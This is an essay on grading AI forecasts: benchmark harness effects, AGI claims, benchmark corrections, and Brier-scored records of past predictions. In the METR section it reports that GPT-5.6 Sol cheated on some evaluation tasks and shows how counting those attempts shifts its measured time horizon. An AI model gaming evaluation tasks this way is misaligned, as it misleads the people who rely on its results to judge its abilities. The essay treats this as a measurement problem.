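The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* shows how judges can reach the wrong grade when they skip steps. In 2023, Nathan Benaich's team predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. When the team graded the prediction in 2024, the wording had become "acquires or builds", and the team scored it as a hit partly because big cloud companies were building their own chips. The team discloses the change, but its reasons don't include any acquisition, so it should have graded the original prediction as a miss.

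Another prediction was that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election. The team graded it "partial" and explained, "Not yet, but there's still time." If there was still time, the question should have stayed open. In October 2026, the team also gave a "partial" to a prediction about that year's US elections, a month before the midterms.

The State of AI Report grades a prediction as "partial" if it had the right direction but failed a specific condition. The team has recorded 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses since 2018. The success rate is 48% if partials count for nothing, and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

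Judges of a long scenario also have to decide how to combine many verdicts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario. That figure weights the predictions by category. The mean of the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain which method they prefer, but it would be better to choose one before seeing the results.

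### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model remembers only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long. This made more difference than how hard the model was set to think:

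| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already argued against the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also could no longer see its earliest moves as the history grew. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

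ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve these games under the Standard conditions. A forecast about what customers will be able to do with AI should use the memory features customers get. If a forecast extends a trend, all the results in that trend need to come from the same harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared scores from different harnesses. Its table puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatch. On the log-odds scale, mixing the harnesses makes the improvement look about three times as large.

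A forecast about ARC-AGI-3 could therefore have several outcomes, depending on its wording:

| Forecast for 3 September 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An AI scores at least 90% | Annulled, since the harnesses disagree |
| An AI scores at least 90% with the Standard harness | No |
| An AI scores at least 90% with any harness that ARC Prize has run | Yes |
| An AI scores higher than the average human tester | Probably yes |

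People can solve all of the games in the last row, but they can still score below 100% because the score also depends on how few moves the player needs. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The "probably" is there because Astra's scores come from a different, semi-private set.

A forecaster could have prevented the dispute by writing "with ARC Prize's Standard harness, on the semi-private games". The harness affects other models' results too. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a study in which better tools, context and feedback raised another model's success rate on 100 coding tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%, with no change to the model.

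### Do the scores show that AGI has arrived?

OpenAI claims in its announcement that Astra "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 test. Its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader claim at the launch, suggesting that people would look back on this time, and perhaps this model, as the creation of AGI (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", alongside Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. Neither man specified a definition, test or threshold. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that OpenAI itself never officially declared that it had built AGI.

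ARC Prize states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize considers solving the games under the Standard conditions necessary for AGI, but not sufficient, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Astra's 62.7% doesn't meet that requirement, and its 99.9% with the other harness wouldn't settle whether it is AGI.

Gary Marcus made a similar objection on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He suggested trying it on the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage.

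Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). The announcement does include a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. It gives no human score for comparison, so the result can't show whether Astra outperforms people, but one would expect a system that could do most jobs to score higher.

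A forecast that "OpenAI's president will say that AGI exists by the end of 2026" has therefore come true. To judge the forecast "AGI will exist by the end of 2026", the judge needs a definition of AGI, and under the charter's definition the evidence so far points to "no".

### When the measurement changes

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts them as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

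Suppose someone had forecast that the horizon would reach a work week (40 hours) by the summer of 2026. The forecast was wrong if the horizon is measured at 11.3 hours and right if it is measured at 71. A forecast of a work month (167 hours) was right only under the highest figure. That figure is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which would take about 18 months at 122 days each. A forecaster who predicted the pace of AI progress perfectly could therefore be wrong about the date by that long, depending on the rule for handling cheating.

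Counting cheating as failure is the best default, because a faked result is useless to a customer. It can understate a model's ability, though, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable. A good question would include the wording "counting any attempt that breaks the task's rules as a failure" and avoid thresholds too long for the tasks to measure.

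A model's measured horizon can change after the fact, even if the model didn't cheat on the tasks. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, then at 5 hours and 20 minutes on its new set of tasks. If a question had asked whether this model would reach five hours, the answer would have been "no" by the first measurement and "yes" by the second. METR's March 2026 correction could then have changed the answer back to "no", because a cut of just over 6% would have put the second estimate below five hours. Such a question should specify which set of tasks to use and whether later corrections count.

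FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had a more basic fault. In 2026 Epoch published a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Wrong answers in the key can make a correct forecast look wrong. If an AI solves 60% of the problems but the key is wrong for a fifth of those, it scores only 48%, and a forecast of "at least 50%" is judged to have failed.

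The correction also reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2% in OpenAI's table match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41, so OpenAI apparently left out two more. According to TNW, OpenAI changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it, including the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A judge who didn't save a copy could disagree with another who had read the same page a few hours earlier.

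When a benchmark may contain errors, the fairest wording is "on the latest corrected version, if someone independent has rerun the model on it within six months of the deadline, and otherwise on the original". This lets the judge use better evidence without waiting indefinitely.

Sources report different scores for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports 33%, which GPT-5.2 achieved on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

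The small number of problems explains much of the difference. A commenter on the institute's post says that the hard section had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. Solving eight would give 53%, so the two figures may be only three problems apart. Todd doesn't say which model or set of problems his figure refers to, but a later model or a different quarter's problems could easily account for the gap.

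The institute's question avoids part of this trouble, because later results can only raise the final figure above 33%. But the problems change each quarter, so a model can score higher just because that quarter's problems are easier. Naming one quarter's set would prevent that. Averaging over four quarters would too, and it would also reduce the effect of luck.

### A gold medal in mathematics

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

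The question "Will an AI score enough for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" gets a "yes", because systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both did. If the olympiad's own graders have to mark the answers, it still gets a "yes", but only Google DeepMind's system counts, since OpenAI had asked three former medallists to grade its answers. If the AI has to be on sale at the time of the contest, neither system counts. Under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2019, an AI has to write proofs that a computer can check, and its developers have to release it as open-source software before the olympiad begins. Neither system met these rules. A question about whether an AI would "win a gold medal" could also get a "no" if read strictly, because only the students get medals.

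These verdicts are consistent with each other. A forecaster interested in mathematical ability could have avoided arguments about medals or software licences by writing "at least 35 points, from official graders, within the students' time limit, whether or not the system is public".

### Has AI written 90% of the code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

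Most people would take "the code" to mean code in general, and on that reading there is no good evidence that the prediction came true. A defender could say that he meant companies like his own, but Anthropic's figures don't settle whether the prediction came true on that reading either. In January 2026, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged (added to its main software) in May 2026. Both figures come from Anthropic and date from after the deadline, and the later figure could be lower than the earlier one.

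People may disagree about whether a forecast came true because they count different things. Suppose a forecast says that AI will write 90% of code. In one month, AI drafts 1,350 lines and people write 150, so AI has written 90% of the lines. The programmers then delete 750 of the AI's lines before merging the rest, which leaves AI with 600 of the 750 merged lines, or 80%. The forecast is therefore correct if they count drafted lines but not if they count merged ones.

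Neither percentage shows how much of the work AI did. In the study of GitHub by Demirer and colleagues, programmers who used AI produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without it. If all the extra lines came from AI, it wrote about 94% of the total (1 − 1/17.3). But they made only 1.3 times as many releases, so 23% of the releases were extra.

Amodei could have prevented the argument by predicting that "AI will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges in September 2025, according to an outside auditor". His more recent predictions are also ambiguous. Observer reports that in January 2026 he said the industry was six to 12 months away from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027, but "most" could refer to tasks, hours or companies.

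### A proof that is still unconfirmed

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid motion and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved it, but notes that nobody has formally validated the result, which could take several years.

A judge can't answer "yes" or "no" to a question about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 while mathematicians are still unsure whether a proposed proof is right. They will probably find out, so the judge should wait rather than annul the question. A well-written question includes a time limit for that wait.

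Winning the prize is a bad criterion for a forecast with a short deadline. Under the institute's rules, a proof must appear in a suitable publication, wait two years, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. Grigori Perelman posted the first part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, but the institute didn't award him the prize until 2010. Even if OpenAI's proof is correct, the forecast "AI wins a Millennium Prize by the end of 2027" will be judged false.

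This wording would work better: "By 31 December 2026, an AI produces a proof that, by 31 December 2030, mathematicians have generally accepted or a proof-checking program has verified." It would also have to limit how much mathematicians can help the AI, since people will otherwise disagree about who solved the problem.

### Grading "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report's own list gives Benaich's whole prediction as "AGI 2027", so the definition wasn't lost when other people summarised it. The other eight predictions all name an event. One is that an AI agent "halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work", without an upgrade to the model. A judge would still need details, such as which tasks count, but would know what to look for.

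Benaich's prediction came true a month before he published it if he adopts Brockman's opinion as the standard, but it will probably fail if he uses the LEAP panel's vote. He could also choose a definition in October 2027, after seeing what AI can do by then, but his grade would depend mostly on that choice. The procedure above requires annulling the prediction unless he defines it soon. A definition published now would be nearly as good as one from October 2026, because so little has happened since. The test on 300 work tasks proposed earlier would be an adequate definition.

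Sceptics make the same mistake. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus forecast, "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." Without a shared definition, he and Benaich could both claim to have been right at the end of 2027. Marcus can at least cite the ten tasks from his bet. He also counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as right.

### Moving the bar

Enthusiasts complain that sceptics raise the standard for AGI whenever AI meets it, while sceptics complain that enthusiasts lower it until existing systems qualify. Testing either complaint requires comparing what someone demands now with what they wrote before the result was known.

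When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so its refusal in September to declare AGI was consistent with its earlier position. The refusal could still look like raising the bar, because ARC Prize has followed each version of its benchmark with a harder one and is already planning the next. ARC Prize had also expected that AI would continue to need more moves than people. It reported that this was wrong after Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

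Marcus's criteria haven't changed either, because the ten tasks have been in writing since December 2024. On 3 September 2026 he knew of none that AI could do. Three days later, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he thought Astra might meet one or two. With a fixed list, the count should change while the tasks stay the same, though the bet's judges will have to settle the count.

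Marcus was less careful about mathematics. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If mathematicians confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, Marcus will have been wrong to dismiss Schmidt's forecast, even if he is right that AGI is still far away.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts Huang's September announcement of AGI as his second of the year. The first time, his working definition was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app which is popular for a short while, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. His definition set a low bar, but in September he gave no definition, so nobody can tell whether he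 had lowered the bar. Marcus says that announcements like this confuse the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

Brockman's case is easier to test. Earlier in 2026 he said he was "70 to 80% there" and that within a couple of years he expected AGI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By September he thought AGI had arrived. AI had improved in between, so he may have had good reason to change his mind. But according to OpenAI's announcement, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and that included credit for partly finished tasks. This score seems too low for a system that can do "almost any" task, so by his own earlier description he seems to have declared AGI too soon.

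People sometimes have good reasons to change a criterion. For example, a test that seemed to require general intelligence may turn out to have a shortcut. The forecaster should then record that AI passed the old test, and publish the new one with a date and an explanation.

Graders can also state in advance what evidence would change their verdicts, so that readers can tell if they later change their standards. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the claims in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three claims as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

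## How past forecasts have scored

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. But predictions about robots, self-driving cars and human-level AI have often been too early.

### Scoring one forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is also better on this score, which has no upper limit.

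In 2022, participants in the XPT forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities for the result in July 2025, which the institute counted as gold:

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 |
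| Domain experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |
| Someone who said 50% | 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 |

Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Saying 0% would worsen the expected score to 0.10, and saying 30% would worsen it to 0.13.

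The Brier and logarithmic scores treat extreme forecasts differently. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore useful for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. But a forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if the event happens, so one careless 0% can ruin a forecaster's whole record.

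The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores also measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. The experts gave the gold medal a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7, and their scores differ by ln 3.7. A reader who trusted the two forecasts equally beforehand should now put about 79% of that trust in the experts' forecast (3.7 / 4.7).

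That is still weak evidence. Someone who correctly gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so a forecasting record needs to cover many questions before it is strong evidence.

### Predictions of human-level AI before 2012

The best-known study of early AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), contains a mistake about experts. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts' predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked no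 different from those of non-experts or from past failures.

But the public version of the database didn't record who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had probably misread a column about how each person had reached their prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

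Armstrong then compared four groups that the data could actually distinguish:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, so the original claim about experts doesn't hold. But the table shows only that AGI researchers were more optimistic, not that any group was more accurate.

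Other findings don't depend on the mistaken column. Predictors disagreed by decades, and most groups favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data don't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

Similarity to failed predictions is weaker evidence against a forecast than it sounds. A 2010 prediction that AI would arrive in 20 years could still be right, even though the same prediction made in 1960 was wrong. The median date among the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' corrected version of the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is 2030, so about half of them can't have failed yet.

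### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. Four of those outcomes concern AI's abilities:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
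| Gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the mean Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups would have scored better by forecasting 50% on every question.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts may have lost their advantage because they expected faster change in other fields too, and the optimism that improved their AI forecasts made their forecasts about climate technology worse. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how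 much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more.

A group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals couldn't beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, and none that they beat the trend algorithm.

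This is only weak evidence for extrapolating AI trends, because the 38 questions also cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. The simple algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for such questions but very badly for AI benchmarks.

### Forecasting benchmarks a year or two ahead

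Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran forecasting contests on MATH and other benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off and hadn't improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, says that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. In both accounts, progress was faster than expected, but because they differ on which group did worse, the contests are a poor basis for ranking the two.

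A later survey had a better result. For a project called AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
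|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to 71.7% and 24%, and the organisers updated the survey some weeks after it opened.)

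Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The biggest miss was on Cybench, where some people thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because they would look dangerous.

The same people did worse on events outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, though, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

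They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The mean Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP panelists underestimated progress on FrontierMath, even though they had more recent evidence than the AI Digest respondents. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and says he was more optimistic than most. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch corrected the benchmark between those dates, so the 94% may not be strictly comparable, but the 2025 score was already higher than Todd's forecast.

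In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

Luck could explain part of that result, since it rests on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post notes that the four best earlier models had solved only one each. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best result from any model, which gives luck more chances to raise the score. Even if luck helped, the panel's forecast for 2026 is already too low, because later results can't reduce the best score.

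The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon were closer. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Mythos at 3.1 hours, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

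The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year amounts to 1.18 doublings, or one every 216 days. That is close to the 207 days in METR's original study, so the experts seem to have roughly extended the old trend. A doubling time of 122 days would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

The experts' figure is probably already too low. If the best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours by November and an 80% horizon four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon would be between 7 and 10 hours. But METR has changed its tasks since the survey, so someone will have to decide which set counts.

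Panelists also underestimated the use of AI. According to Todd, most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but revenue had reached $100 billion by July.

ForecastBench, the benchmark discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, compares how well AI models and people predict real events. The median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes results that fit a tie better than a win for AI, so this forecast is still open. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the questions settled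 so far favour short-term topics with plenty of data.

### Tasks from the 2016 expert survey

The 2016 round of ESPAI is old enough to test forecasts over several years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presented the results, noted that many of the milestones were forecast for the next decade, so their outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were.

Levermore (2023) checked 32 of the tasks in February 2023. AI had publicly done ten of them, and he estimated that the experts had expected about nine. These are the tasks, grouped by whether the experts' 50% date had passed and whether AI had done the task:

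| Verdict in February 2023 | Number of tasks | Examples, with the experts' 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | Writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions (all 2026) |
| Done, and the 50% date had passed | 4 | Winning at poker (2019), answering factual questions (2021) |
| Late | 4 | Winning at Angry Birds (2020), winning at StarCraft (2021), folding laundry (2022) |
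| Not done, but not yet due | 18 | Assembling any LEGO set (2026), writing a bestselling novel (2046) |

Some of the late tasks are hard to judge. The survey asked what a leading lab could do within a year, but Levermore could only count published results. The conditions of a task also matter. The survey's StarCraft II task was to play at the top level from video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019, but it received information through a software interface. Folding laundry is more convincing evidence of a delay, since many people would pay for a robot that could do it.

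To score the forecasts, Levermore rounded each probability to 10%, 50% or 90%:

| Rounded probability | Tasks | Done |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

For the 10% row, the squared errors are 0.81 for each task that AI had done and 0.01 for each that it hadn't. The mean for the whole table is

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21.

Levermore then rescored the forecasts with all the experts' dates moved earlier or later by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5. The scores were worse, between 0.24 and 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so the experts had some idea which tasks would come first.

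But 0.21 isn't impressive. Someone who knew only that AI would do ten of the 32 tasks could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.3125 × 0.6875, which is also about 0.21. Nobody in 2016 knew how many tasks AI would do, though, and the rounding makes the experts look worse than they were. Changing the 10% forecasts to 20%, for example, would improve the score to 0.20. Still, the result is stronger evidence that the experts got the overall pace about right than that they were good at judging individual tasks.

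Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. He admits that some of his verdicts are subjective, and anywhere from 7 to 15 tasks could plausibly count as done. A new grading would be more informative, because by August 2026, 28 of the 32 tasks had passed the date by which the experts gave AI a 50% chance of doing them.

Later respondents don't seem to have thought that AI was ahead of schedule. Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks and found that the date had moved later for 15. They asked about every old task, including any they thought AI could already do. Respondents may therefore have had stricter standards than Levermore, or known less about results outside their own specialities.

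The researchers' largest error may turn out to be about mathematics. According to Todd, their median forecast in the December 2024 round was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, that date was about 28 years too late. Todd would also receive a Brier score of 0.86, because he gave such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

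### Scoring the trends

Benchmark-based forecasts should be scored the same way. A forecast made in early 2025 using METR's original doubling time of 207 days, and starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, would have predicted a 16-hour horizon in June 2027, after four doublings, or 828 days. The Mythos preview reached 16 hours in 384 days, 15 months earlier than predicted. The trend would have predicted a horizon of 3.6 hours when METR evaluated it.

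Even the fast end of METR's published interval for the doubling time, 166 days, predicts only five hours, so the interval wouldn't have covered the error. A forecast based only on the newest models would have been more accurate, but METR had little confidence in such a short trend at the time. Extending the longer trend was better than assuming no change, but it still predicted much slower progress than occurred.

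METR's own forecast of month-long tasks around mid-2029 looks too late, but nobody can score it until AI reaches that horizon.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred on most measures. Its authors first estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later estimated 70 to 90%. At 70 to 90% of that pace, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after its publication would take 27 to 34 months. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

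Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That is fair if predicting progress 10 to 30% too fast is a smaller error than predicting for 2030 what happened in 2025. But the scenario's authors graded it themselves, and a full score would also have to include the probabilities they gave to slower paths.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than chance. He was most accurate where he knew the area well or could extrapolate from numerical trends, and less accurate where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot".

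### Company leaders and other optimists

In his October 2026 comparison, Todd ranks the groups by how badly they misjudged AI progress over the previous 18 months. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. In his view, only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months to happen.

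The rule allows a wide range of dates. In January 2026 Dario Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering. Multiplying that time by one to three gives any date from July 2026 to January 2029. A fair comparison would first list every dated prediction the leaders made, then score them all.

Todd also scores his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that most people underestimated the pace of progress supports his side of the debate. However, he reports that two of his LEAP forecasts missed because they were much too low, while three were on course to fall within his stated ranges. He also says his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

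His ranking doesn't hold for every question. On METR's time horizon, LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts did. Progress was also unusually fast during the 18 months he chose, so anyone who expected slow progress was bound to do badly.

Over longer periods, some of the most famous predictions about AI were far too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton has since said he was thinking only of reading images, which is one part of the job. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first paid robotaxi service began in 2025, with a few cars in one city.

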